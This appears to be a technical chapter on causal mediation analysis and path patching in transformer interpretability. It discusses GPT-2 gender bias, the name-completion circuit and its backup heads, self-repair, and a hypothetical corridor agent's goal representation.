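Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, interpret direct effects another way, by splitting the treatment into separable components and intervening on each. For a drug, this would require a version that lacks the headache-causing ingredient but is otherwise the same, and chemists may not be able to make one. The split is easy in a transformer, because a researcher can set the goal representation to the value it has when the instruction names room A while every other component processes an instruction that names room B.

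### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues applied these definitions to gender bias in GPT-2, a language model from 2019, testing five versions with 82 million to 1.6 billion weights. Mueller and colleagues credit this work with popularizing causal methods in interpretability. In one set of experiments, the baseline prompt was, for example, "The nurse said that", and the output measure was the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she". The intervention replaced the profession with a word for the gender opposite to its stereotype, so "nurse" became "man".

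In Vig and colleagues' example, GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4% after "The nurse said that", a he-to-she ratio of about 0.14. After "The man said that", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. They measured each effect as the proportional change in this ratio, so the total effect was 13.1/0.14 − 1, or roughly 93. They combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions to get 2,873 examples. The average total effect was 112.3 for the 12-layer small version of GPT-2 and 0.12 for a network of the same design with random weights, so the bias evidently came from training.

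They then used individual neurons at the profession word as mediators, inserting the values from "man" while the rest of the network processed "nurse". This is denoising, which measures the pure indirect effect. Changing about 4% of the neurons was enough to match the effect of changing all of them, and more than half of that 4% were in the first two layers.

The experiments on attention heads used longer sentences from Winobias, a test of how models interpret pronouns. For example, the model could continue "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she" with "was caring" or "was screaming". The intervention changed "she" to "he", and the mediators were the weights that determine how much each head attends to each earlier word. In the small model, intervening on 10 of the 144 heads matched the effect of intervening on all of them, and the most influential heads were in the middle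 layers. In every version except the smallest, the combined indirect effect through the heads was larger than the direct effect.

Vig and colleagues were surprised that the direct and indirect effects of the heads roughly added up to the total effect, as they would in a linear model. This requires the pure and total indirect effects to be about equal, so that the interaction is near zero. To check, they plotted the two indirect effects against each other for every head and every Winobias example. The best-fitting line had a slope of 1.04 and an R² of 0.78. The two effects therefore agree on average, but about a fifth of the variation is unexplained, so they could still differ considerably for a particular head on a particular sentence.

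Their results for neurons were far from additive. In the small model, the effects of changing neurons one at a time summed to 4.0, but changing all of them together had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons work synergistically, though part of the gap may come from how they measured the output. They used the ratio of two probabilities, which is the exponential of the logit difference, so contributions that add in logits multiply in the ratio. If ten neurons each added 0.46 to the logit difference without interacting, each alone would raise the ratio by 58%, for a sum of 5.8, but together they would multiply it by about 100. The average effect on Winobias was only 0.25, and the two scales nearly agree for changes that small, which may be part of why the heads looked additive.

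Vaidvanathan and colleagues explain the small interaction among the heads differently. They proved that its size depends on how far the change of prompt moves the mediator and the bypass, and on how sharply the later computation curves between the two states. Replacing "she" with "he" probably moves the mediator and the bypass only a little. In the corridor formula, if X and M go from 0 to 0.1 instead of 1, the interaction makes up 0.03 of a total effect of 0.33, or 9% instead of half. The goal representation's share is then 61% by one measure and 70% by the other.

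Near-zero interaction therefore depends on both the model and the pair of prompts, and later work found that it fails for other tasks and larger changes. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 by each indirect effect. Even on a gender-bias task taken from Vig and colleagues, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.603, where 1 would mean an identical order. A goal experiment could easily have more interaction than this. Changing "room A" to "room B" alters only one letter of the prompt, but the activations may still change a lot.

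### Which effect bears on steering

These experiments all treat the prompt as the cause and measure how much of its effect passes through a component. For the corridor agent, this would measure how much of the instruction's effect on the choice of door passes through the goal representation, but not how the representation influences the choice. In both of the original corridor networks, the instruction acts only through the goal representation. The pure and total indirect effects therefore both equal the full change from −4 to +4, the natural direct effect is zero, and 100% of the effect is attributed to the goal representation, whether it steers or primes.

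The interaction doesn't distinguish them either. In a term like 3XM, X is the instruction, so the term shows that the goal representation's effect depends on what the instruction does elsewhere in the network, for example through a second copy of the room's name. Steering requires the goal to combine with the situation, and the term can't show that because the map is the same in all four runs. The map-using network steers, but its interaction in this experiment is zero.

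Steering depends on how the goal representation's effect divides among the paths that follow it. The same formulas apply, but the goal representation is now the cause, and the mediator is a later component, such as an MLP that appears to combine the goal with the map. Suppose an agent both steers and primes. With the instruction and the map unchanged, an experimenter replaces the goal representation for room B with the one for room A, and the logit difference rises from −4 to +4. She repeats the swap while holding the MLP's output at its room B value, and the logit difference rises only to +2. The representation's natural direct effect, relative to this MLP, is therefore 6 of the 8 points. If she instead keeps the representation for room B and gives the MLP the output it had for room A, the logit difference rises by 2. The two effects add up to the full 8 points, so there is no interaction,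 and the MLP carries a quarter of the effect.

The "direct" effect here includes every route that avoids the chosen MLP, so the 6 points don't establish that this agent mostly primes. Some of that effect might pass through another component that also reads the map, and path patching can help separate such routes. The 2 points may not be steering either, because an MLP can pass on a fixed association between "room A" and "left" just as a direct connection can. To count them as steering, the experimenter has to show that the MLP's contribution switches between left and right when someone swaps the rooms on the map.

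## When components back each other up or depend on each other

Removing a component can leave the output unchanged even if that component produced it. Suppose the corridor agent stores its goal twice, and later layers use the second copy only if the first is missing. The logit difference is 0 when the instruction names no room and +4 when it names room A. If we replace the first copy with its value from the no-room run, later layers use the second copy and the logit difference stays at +4. The first copy's total indirect effect is therefore zero, although it produced the answer in the original run. The logit difference drops to 0 only if we replace both copies.

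The reverse can happen when components depend on each other. Suppose the agent has one copy of its goal and needs a map to use it, and the baseline prompt contains neither a room nor a map. Adding the goal representation to the baseline run changes nothing, but removing it from the full run eliminates all 4 points, even though those points depend just as much on the map.

### A circuit that completes names

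Both patterns occur in GPT-2 small. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it completes sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names. For example, the right completion of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56.

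Wang and colleagues traced this behavior to a circuit, a set of components that together carry it out. Theirs has 26 of the model's 144 heads, which do different jobs:

- Duplicate token heads look back from the second "John" to the first and record where it was. Induction heads do the same with the help of previous token heads.
- S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") bring this information to the end of the sentence, where it keeps the name movers from attending to "John".
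- Name mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.
- Negative name mover heads lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this keeps the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

To test the circuit, the researchers replaced heads' outputs with their averages over sentences with three names, all different. They expected the model to fail when they knocked out all three name movers at once, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads were now writing the right name. They picked the eight heads with the largest direct effect after the knockout and called them backup name movers. Before the knockout, four of the eight had behaved much like name movers, two had copied both names equally, and two had favored "John".

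Because of backups, a circuit can perform as well as the whole model and still be incomplete. If a model runs two identical circuits in parallel and needs only one of them, either circuit alone will pass a performance test. To test for completeness, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from their circuit and from the whole model and compared the results. The two still behaved alike after the removal of random sets of heads or whole classes such as the name movers. But a search for the worst case found sets whose removal made the two differ by up to 3.09 points, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit is incomplete even though it includes eight backups.

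### Self-repair in other models

Wang and colleagues guessed that backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. *The Hydra Effect* found the same behavior in a 7-billion-weight language model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation. The model completed factual prompts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. When the experimenters replaced the output of one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the right answer than before. Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost score.

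Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for such self-repair on ordinary text by removing one head at a time from models of several families. They compared how much a head directly adds to the correct next word's logit with how much the logit falls when they remove the head. If a head adds 0.5 but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the network has repaired 0.3. They found repair in many later layers, but the amount varied greatly from one word to the next, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

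Some of this repair comes from rescaling. Before computing the logits, the network divides the final stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the division magnifies what the other components wrote. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this rescaling alone makes up for 30% of a head's direct effect. They warn that other apparent repair may also be a by-product of activations that don't occur in normal use. They also observed the "backup" name movers moving names in general text, so backup is probably not these heads' only function.

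### Takeover and cancellation

Rushing and Nanda consider a head that has a large direct effect but whose removal changes nothing, and ask whether it is irrelevant or important but compensated for. The answer depends on what the later components were doing before the removal, as a toy model in *The Hydra Effect* shows. In this model, one component writes x, a later one writes f, and the output is x + f.

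- In self-repair, f is 0 as long as the first component works and supplies the missing value when it doesn't. The output is the same either way.
- In erasure, f is always −x, so the output is 0 with or without the first component.

Removing the first component has no effect on the output under either self-repair or erasure. With self-repair, that component determined the output of the intact network, and a backup took over when it was removed. A goal representation may therefore well be steering the output even if removing it has no effect. If later layers erase its contribution, however, it isn't steering, at least not by that route.

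Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair is mostly a form of cancellation. In their view, the components that seem to compensate are counterweights, which already oppose the removed component in the intact network and weaken when its signal disappears. Removing a component gives only one data point, so it can't distinguish this gradual response from a backup that switches on.

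Ahmad and colleagues therefore changed the signal in steps. They used four language models that judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly over half of the effect on the verdict, and the researchers moved these neurons gradually from their normal values to the values they take for the opposite statement. Of the 81 downstream directions they tested, mostly single neurons or similar units, 68 responded roughly in proportion, 52 of them as counterweights. The contribution of a backup that switched on at some point would instead have stayed flat and then risen. Lines fitted to three settings predicted the settings in between with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. In the name-completion circuit, seven of the ten heads they could reach followed such a line, and all seven were counterweights.

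This is good evidence against a sudden switch in those components. But a backup that took over gradually would also produce a straight line, so we need to know whether a component opposed the answer to begin with. The neurons that Ahmad and colleagues feature did oppose it. One in Gemma started at −2.1 and rose to +3.9 as they weakened and then reversed the signal. They had chosen the 81 directions because these write words related to truth or falsity, so components that oppose the answer may be less common elsewhere.

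Cancellation also occurs in ordinary runs, when nobody intervenes. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighboring layers write into the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer partly reversed what the previous layer had written, especially in the first two-thirds of the network. One of the two exceptions was GPT-2, the source of the best-known example of self-repair. In the other five families, a layer could partly erase a goal that the previous layer wrote.

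### How much the interaction can hide

A head's interaction is negative when other components compensate for its absence and positive when the head depends on them. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the interaction for every head in GPT-2 small, using 1,000 pairs of prompts. Each corrupted prompt had the same sentence structure as the clean one but three new names, none repeated. Their "NIE" is the total indirect effect. The table gives some of their averages, in points of logit difference. "L9H9" means head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero.

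| Head | Role | Pure indirect effect | Interaction | Total indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

Inserting L9H9's clean output into the corrupted run adds a signal for "Mary", whom the corrupted sentence doesn't mention, and raises the logit difference by 2.575, more than for any other head. Removing L9H9 from the clean run lowers the logit difference by only 0.294, because the rest of the network compensates for almost all of the loss. The head therefore ranks first by pure indirect effect and twelfth by total indirect effect. Removing another head, L9H6, even improves the model's performance.

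Removing L8H6 from the clean run lowers the score by 1.214 points, more than removing any other head, but adding its output to the corrupted run has no effect. L8H6 helps the name movers avoid "John", and the corrupted sentence has no "Mary" for them to copy instead. The 1.214-point drop also depends on the name movers, because L8H6 never writes the answer itself.

The interaction doesn't show which components compensate. Of the four backups that resemble name movers, three have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are knocked out. Wang and colleagues chose the backups by how much they contributed after the knockout, rather than by how much that contribution had grown. The effect of L10H2, a backup that copies both names, does grow, from 0.05 to 0.31. The effect of L11H2 changes from −0.36 to 0.24, as expected if it acts as a counterweight to the name movers.

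Vaidyanathan and colleagues express the link between distance, curvature and interaction as an upper limit:

|interaction| ≤ (distance the component moves) × (distance its bypass moves) × (maximum curvature of the later computation).

When the two prompts are similar, the distances are short and the limit is low, so the two indirect effects should rank heads in nearly the same order. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation was 0.996 for a task that changes only a noun between singular and plural. For name completion, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names and 0.509 when it used three new ones. With three new names in the larger GPT-2 medium, the correlation fell to 0.15, so the two rankings were only weakly related.

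Experimenters can avoid the problem by keeping their prompts similar, but this can also hide components. When the names are swapped, both prompts contain a repeated name, so the activations of the heads that detect repetition differ less between them. All four induction heads drop out of the top 26 by total indirect effect, including L5H5, which ranks second when the corrupted prompt has new names.

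A group of heads can help or harm the model's performance depending on which other heads are intact. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, whereas replacing only the 26 in the circuit lowered it by 4.75. The 118 heads outside the circuit explain the difference. Replacing them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit has already been replaced, because without the circuit they push the model toward the wrong name.

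### Searching for backups

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that tests on single components of an intact network can miss a backup entirely. They constructed a case in which a dormant backup and an irrelevant component have the same activation, the same effect when removed alone, and the same effect on the output when changed slightly. Any score based only on these three measurements is therefore the same for both, and the two behave differently only after the component that the backup replaces is removed.

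Gong and colleagues therefore remove the main components and check which others become more important. In their version of the name-completion experiment, removing the three name movers changed the logit difference, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing them along with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as expected from the separate effects. They ranked the remaining heads by how much the effect of removing each one grew once the name movers were gone. This ranking placed a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score that used only the intact network.

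This success is compatible with the finding that three backups barely gain. Gong and colleagues measured changes across the whole output distribution, not just between the two names, and a head can rank highly just by gaining more than most others. The method also requires the researcher to already know which components to remove. When Gong and colleagues removed other trios of heads that did similar damage, the ranking no longer identified the backups.

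### Preemption and pinning

Philosophers call a case with a backup cause preemption. In the standard example, two children, Suzy and Billy, each throw a rock at the same bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it if she hadn't thrown. Her throw clearly caused the bottle to break, even though it made no difference to whether the bottle broke.

Theories of actual causality, which ask what caused a particular event, resolve this by holding part of the real course of events fixed. Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we keep that fact fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw counts as a cause. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to networks in *Slaying the Hydra*. They patch some components and pin others downstream, called witnesses, at their pre-patch values so that the witnesses can't compensate.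 Researchers rarely know which components to pin, so the method averages over many choices.

Pinning reverses the ranking of the heads in the name-completion circuit. Without pinning, the backups had a total indirect effect of 0.74, compared with only 0.14 for the name movers, which are the primary heads. With pinning, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. We would expect the second ranking from the heads' roles, just as Suzy gets the credit once Billy's rock is held back.

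Trying every combination of patched and pinned components would take too long in a large model, so the same researchers built a search method called JuntaLearner. Each head has an adjustable score that determines how likely the method is to select it. At every step, the method draws several sets of heads, patches each set, and raises the scores of heads whose sets damaged the answer most. It starts with large sets, which can catch a component together with its backup, and moves to smaller ones to find which members matter. For GPT-2 small, the default sizes run from 20 heads down to 1.

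JuntaLearner has so far improved only modestly on patching heads one at a time. *Slaying the Hydra* compared the two on five tasks in each of three models, scoring how thoroughly removing the top-ranked heads destroyed the behavior, with a bonus for smaller sets. JuntaLearner scored 0.67 when tuned to each task and 0.65 with one setting per model, while patching scored 0.64. Tuning made more difference when the score also penalized damage to other tasks, raising it from 0.47 to 0.54. On Llama-3.1-8B, the largest model, training JuntaLearner took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for patching every head. On the two smaller models, JuntaLearner was two to eight times slower than patching.

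Pinning contributed little to these results. Pinning all eligible heads lowered every score on GPT-2 small and Llama. On Qwen3, it reduced damage to other tasks but worsened the remaining scores. The default settings for all three models pin nothing. Most of the benefit seems to come from patching components in sets, which already exposes many backups. The main experiments also covered only attention heads, so they would miss a backup in an MLP.

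### Judging a goal representation by its score

If removing a goal representation barely changes the corridor agent's answer, the representation may be idle, later layers may be erasing it, or it may have a backup. Inserting the representation into a run without a goal can help tell these apart. In the agent with two copies, inserting either copy alone raises the logit difference from 0 to +4, which an idle representation could not do. The inserted copy still might not be the one the agent normally uses, because a dormant backup would also raise the difference.

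To find the other copy, a researcher can use Gong and colleagues' method: remove the goal representation, then look for components whose removal now matters more than before. She then patches those components and the goal representation together. If only the joint patch changes the answer, the goal representation's low score was not a reason to dismiss it. But the joint effect doesn't show how the copies influence the answer, because two copies that both prime "left" back each other up just as well as two that work through the map.

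Pinning needs more care here than in the rock-throwing case, because a goal representation that steers the output does so through later components. If the researcher pins the MLP that combines the goal with the map, she blocks the steering along with any compensation. The remaining effect may be mostly priming, as in the earlier example where pinning that MLP left 6 of the 8 points. Patching all the copies of the goal together avoids this problem, because the MLP can still respond to the change.

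A large score can overstate what a component does on its own. If removing the goal representation causes a 4-point drop, part of that drop may depend on the components that read the map, just as L8H6's 1.214 points depend partly on the name movers. Such dependence is consistent with steering, which requires the goal to work together with information about the situation. When the baseline prompt has neither a room nor a map, inserting the goal representation should do nothing in the map-using network but should still favor "left" in the network that primes. Steering therefore predicts a positive interaction in this experiment. But a priming route could also produce one if it operates only when some other component detects that the prompt asks for a direction. To distinguish the two, the researcher has to keep the request for a direction in both prompts and change only the map.

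## Following a single route with path patching

In the agent that both steers and primes, 6 of the goal representation's 8 points reached the output by routes that bypassed the frozen MLP. To measure one of those routes separately, an experimenter has to change the value the goal representation sends along it and keep the old values on every other route. The resulting change in output is a path-specific effect.

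### Path-specific effects and the recanting witness

Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, define the path-specific effect on a causal graph. The researcher picks the arrows that make up the routes of interest, then changes the input from a reference value to a new one. Each variable passes on its current value along the chosen arrows, and the value it would have had under the reference input along all the others. The path-specific effect is the resulting change in the outcome. If the only chosen arrow is the one from the input to the outcome, this is the natural direct effect.

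Their example is AZT, an AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics. The drug, the pneumonia and the antibiotics all affect survival. Suppose we want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. Pneumonia would then have to affect survival as it does with AZT, but affect the use of antibiotics as it does without AZT. Avin and his coauthors call a variable like pneumonia a recanting witness, after a witness who changes their story. A recanting witness lies on a chosen route from the cause, and both a chosen route and an excluded one lead from it to the outcome.

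Avin and colleagues proved that when there is a recanting witness, experiments on the variables cannot in general determine the path-specific effect, although they can in special cases such as linear systems. Their proof, like the earlier aspirin example, relies on two populations that would give identical results in every experiment. In a version for AZT, the drug raises the share of patients who get pneumonia from one third to two thirds in both populations. In the first, AZT causes pneumonia in everyone who would otherwise have avoided it and prevents it in everyone else. In the second, a third get pneumonia either way, a third only with AZT, and a third never. Suppose patients take antibiotics exactly when they have pneumonia, and pneumonia is fatal without them. If everyone received AZT but took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it, two thirds of the first population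 would die, but only one third of the second.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues point out that the residual stream in a transformer creates a recanting witness for every mediator, because it carries the same information both into the mediator and around it. In medicine this would rule out the analysis, but a network researcher can run the model on both inputs, store both values of the witness, and pass each value to a different downstream component. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) explains that patching a component's output, as in ordinary activation patching, is the same as patching every arrow that leaves it, so patching a single arrow is a narrower version of that intervention.

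### Four runs

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to trace the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small. They patched routes from one attention head, the sender, to chosen receivers, either the final residual stream or an input to other heads. A head has three kinds of input, used for its queries, keys and values. It compares the query at the current position with the key at each earlier position, and the better the match, the more of that position's value it copies.

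The method takes four runs:

1. The network processes the new input, and the experimenter stores its activations.
2. It processes the original input, and the experimenter stores those activations too.
3. It processes the original input again, with the sender set to its value from the new input and every other attention head frozen at its original value. The MLPs and the normalization steps recompute. The experimenter stores what the receivers would now take in.
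4. It processes the original input once more, with the sender back at its original value. The experimenter overwrites only the receivers, lets everything after them recompute, and compares the logit difference with that of the ordinary run.

Freezing the other heads in the third run blocks any route from the sender to a receiver that passes through another head. But it also stops later heads from responding to the receivers, so a fourth run is needed. When the receiver is the final stream, only the logits come after it, so the third run is enough.

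Wang and colleagues worked backward from the output. They first made the final stream the receiver and found the name movers, which lowered the logit difference when patched, and the negative name movers, which raised it. They then made the name movers' queries the receivers and found the four S-inhibition heads. Patching all four at once made the name movers attend more to the repeated name. When they made the S-inhibition heads' values the receivers, they found duplicate token heads and induction heads.

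Knowing the route still leaves open what information travels along it. To find out, Wang and colleagues took the S-inhibition heads' outputs from sentences that changed where the repeated name had first appeared, which name it was, or both. The logit difference was roughly

2.31 × position + 0.99 × name,

where each term is 1 if the information is unchanged and −1 if it is reversed, and the name term is 0 if the names are unrelated. The heads therefore mostly pass on a position to avoid. When both kinds of information were reversed, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model favored the wrong name almost as strongly as it had favored the right one.

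### Testing a set of routes

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any number of routes through any network. In their small example, a network has two layers, f₀ and f₁, and each adds its result to a running total:

y = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x.

The input x appears four times, once for each route to the output. They give every route its own copy:

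y = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀.

Suppose a researcher claims that the second layer doesn't use what the first layer wrote. To test this, she sets x₃ to a different input and leaves the other copies alone. If the claim is right, the output stays the same.

A fuller explanation names all the routes that matter, and the test gives every other route a different input. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues score it by

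proportion explained = 1 − (average error with only the named routes intact) / (average error with no routes intact).

A score of 100% means that the restricted network matches the original on every example. A bad explanation can score below zero.

They tried this on induction, the behavior that lets a model continue "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N" with "athan". In the standard explanation, a previous token head marks "athan" as the token that came after "N", and an induction head at the second "N" finds that mark and copies the token. They studied a transformer with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs, using 100,000 text excerpts. They measured error as the absolute change in the model's prediction loss, and their baseline cut every route through the two induction heads.

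| Routes in the explanation | Proportion explained |
|---|---|
| Standard explanation only | 28.2% |
| Adding routes on which first-layer heads pass on information about the same tokens | 48.6% |
| Adding routes that match up to three tokens of context | 55.2% |
| Adding routes for copying tokens just because they appeared earlier | 73.5% |

The standard explanation describes a real mechanism but leaves out most of what these heads do. The last addition came from looking at individual words where the restricted model did worse. One of the two heads appeared to copy earlier words whether or not the context matched, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call parroting. Parroting resembles priming, and the same head also carries a mechanism that does respond to context.

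As with Wang and colleagues' parallel circuits, a high score doesn't show that the named routes are the only ones. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a majority vote. If the majority of five copies of a goal determined the corridor agent's answer, an explanation could leave out two of them without lowering its score. Causal scrubbing, covered in the next section, generalizes this test to claims about what the components compute.

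### Recent uses and approximations

Researchers still use path patching much as Wang and colleagues did. In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) studied how GPT-2 Medium completes arguments of the form "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". They found a head that suppresses the wrong answer, B, and used path patching to trace its input to four induction heads. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) found four groups of heads that together account for much of the model's ability to track which object is in which box. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) patches values and queries separately to distinguish senders that supply what a receiver copies from senders that change where it attends. It found that 38 of the model's 672 heads were enough to recover most of the behavior.

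The method is slow because each sender needs its own runs for each set of receivers. *APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) first discards heads that look irrelevant, which cuts the search by 56% on average, and then runs path patching on the rest. This saves 60% to 93% of the time. The search covers only attention heads, so the resulting circuit would omit an MLP that combined the goal with the map. Attribution patching is a faster alternative that estimates the effects from gradients. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), it needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, and later versions score individual arrows. But the estimate is linear, so it is likely to be least accurate where components interact strongly.

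### What "direct" means

Wang and colleagues call a head's effect on the output direct if it doesn't pass through another attention head. They let the MLPs recompute, so a route from a head through three MLPs to the output still counts as direct.

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, treated the MLPs as separate components. They prompted GPT-2 small with text such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", for which any two-digit ending above 32 is acceptable. They replaced the start year's last two digits with 01 along chosen routes to remove the relevant information. Patching the route from MLP 8 straight to the output reduced performance by 14%, whereas patching its routes through later MLPs reduced it by 39%. For MLP 10, the corresponding reductions were 56% and 16%. Wang and colleagues' rule would have counted all of these routes as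 direct.

*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) uses a similarly narrow definition of the direct effect. It swaps a component's output just before the final normalization, so the swap can't affect any later head or MLP. It then subtracts this direct effect from the total to get the indirect effect, which therefore also includes any interaction between the direct and indirect paths.

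The experimenter must also choose whether to recompute the final normalization after a patch or freeze its scale. Suppose a patch makes the final stream 25% larger but adds nothing that favors either "left" or "right". Recomputing the normalization divides everything by 1.25, so a logit difference of 4 falls to 3.2, whereas with a frozen scale it stays at 4. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) includes a check for this effect. The researchers patched late MLPs in models choosing between two tools and calculated how much of the change in output came from what the MLPs wrote toward one tool's name rather than the other's. The median was 98% of the measured change in Gemma and 100% in Qwen, so rescaling contributed almost nothing.

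A direct effect is therefore the effect that remains when certain components can't respond. Anyone who reports one should list those components.

### Rooms A and B

In the corridor example, suppose one attention head, the sender, copies the goal from the instruction to the last position, and its output is the goal representation. The original instruction names room B, and the new one names room A. Both runs have the same map, with room A on the left. Replacing the whole goal representation raises the logit difference from −4 to +4.

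The experimenter patches three routes in turn, freezing both heads and MLPs to keep each route separate. The difference rises by 2 points when the receiver is the final stream, and by 4 when the receivers are the queries of the heads that read the map. The route through the MLP from the earlier example accounts for the last 2. The three effects add up to 8, so the routes don't interact in this example.

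The route through the queries looks most like steering. With room A in their queries, the map-reading heads should attend to room A's place on the map and copy the door they find there. The experimenter can check this by looking at their attention, as Wang and colleagues did with the name movers. She can also repeat the experiment with the rooms swapped on the map:

| Route from the goal representation | Effect with A on the left | Effect with A on the right |
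|---|---|---|
| Straight to the final stream | +2 | +2 |
| Through the map-reading heads' queries | +4 | −4 |
| Through the MLP, if it uses the map | +2 | −2 |
| Through the MLP, if it passes on a fixed association | +2 | +2 |

If the MLP uses the map, the total effect on the swapped map is −4, half the size of the original effect and in the opposite direction. The agent still picks the right door, but by a smaller margin, because the priming now opposes the steering.

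If the experimenter had followed Wang and colleagues' rule and let the MLPs recompute, she would have measured the first and third routes together as one direct effect of 4 points. On the original map, she couldn't have told whether any of those points came from steering. On the swapped map, the combined effect would have been zero if the MLP used the map, and she might have concluded that the goal had no direct influence.

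### Direct routes can be guided, and indirect ones can be deviant

It is tempting to treat the direct effect of a goal representation as the side channel and its indirect effect as the steering. For the table's first route, that is right, for a reason that is easy to state. If every later head and MLP is frozen, the only change in the final stream is the change in the goal representation itself. Apart from normalization, the effect on the logit difference is then

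(output direction for "left" − output direction for "right") · (new representation − old representation).

This formula doesn't include the map, so if the goal representation was also formed without it, this route can only give a fixed push toward one word.

But a researcher may pick a representation from a later layer, after the network has combined the goal with the map. That representation could carry both "room A" and "left". Its direct route to the output would then be the last step of a choice guided by the goal. To check, the researcher can record the representation on both maps. If it pushes the output toward "left" on one map and toward "right" when the rooms are swapped, it contains information from the map.

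Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found a direct route of this kind. They gave GPT-2 Medium a list of three colored objects and asked for the color of one of them. Mover heads copied a color to the output, and three earlier heads supplied the mover heads' queries with information about which object the question named. When the researchers stopped those three heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, about the same as picking one of the three colors at random. Doing the same to random heads from those layers left accuracy at 49.9%. The mover heads still had their direct route to the output, but they no longer used the question to choose which color to copy. Of the 32 most important heads in this circuit, 25 were also among the 32 most important in the circuit the model uses to complete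 names.

The heads in Hanna and colleagues' circuit are harder to classify. If we translate their output directly into words, the top word is the start year itself. For a war that began in 1732, that is "32", which is a wrong answer. If we looked only at the output, we would take this for priming. But the later MLPs use the same signal to raise the scores of the years after 32. A single pattern can therefore push toward one word directly while also informing the choice through another route.

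A longer route can also carry information without adjusting it to the situation. Hanna and colleagues gave the model prompts saying that something *ended* in a certain year and asking when it *started*. The model still predicted later years, using the same circuit. The information passed through several attention heads and MLPs, but none of them adjusted for the word that reversed the task. A corridor agent could similarly pass its goal through many layers and still prime "left" regardless of the situation.

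An indirect route can also carry a disturbance, as with the climber's nerves. If an unusually large pattern for room B disrupts the map-reading heads, its whole effect passes through them, and path patching will find a strong route from the goal representation to the components that should do the steering.

Negative effects are also easy to misread. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applied path patching to a transformer that classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions. One head in the first layer had a direct effect of +4.25, while three heads in the next layer had effects between −1.13 and −2.95. The paper attributes the negative effects to a mismatch. Those heads' outputs depend on the first head's signal, it argues, so inserting one of them alone worsens performance. That is plausible, but a head that normally lowers the correct answer's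 score, like GPT-2's negative name movers, would also have a negative effect.

Using a real alternative goal instead of noise avoids some of the disturbances that noise causes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave prompts such as "The organization estimates that 50-" to GPT-2 small, which continued them with another number 88.1% of the time without any intervention. Adding noise to the input of one head reduced this to 82.5%, but giving the head a different number left it at 88.0%. The head may help the model predict that a number should come next without affecting which one. In the corridor, replacing room B's pattern with room A's should likewise not disturb any component that only detects a request for a direction.

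That precaution won't help if room B's own pattern is what disrupts the map-reading heads. Testing more rooms will help, and path patching also lets the experimenter see where those heads attend. If the goal steers the output, patching each goal into the heads' queries should move their attention to that goal's room on the map. If the patterns only disrupt the heads, their attention will scatter or stay in the same place.

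## Testing a whole explanation with causal scrubbing

Path patching can show that a goal representation reaches the answer through the map-reading heads. A full explanation of the corridor agent would also have to include what those heads compute, such as which door leads to the named room. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), by Lawrence Chan and colleagues at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, proposes a way to test all such claims about a network at once. If a researcher is right that two activations carry the same information, swapping them should not change the network's behavior.

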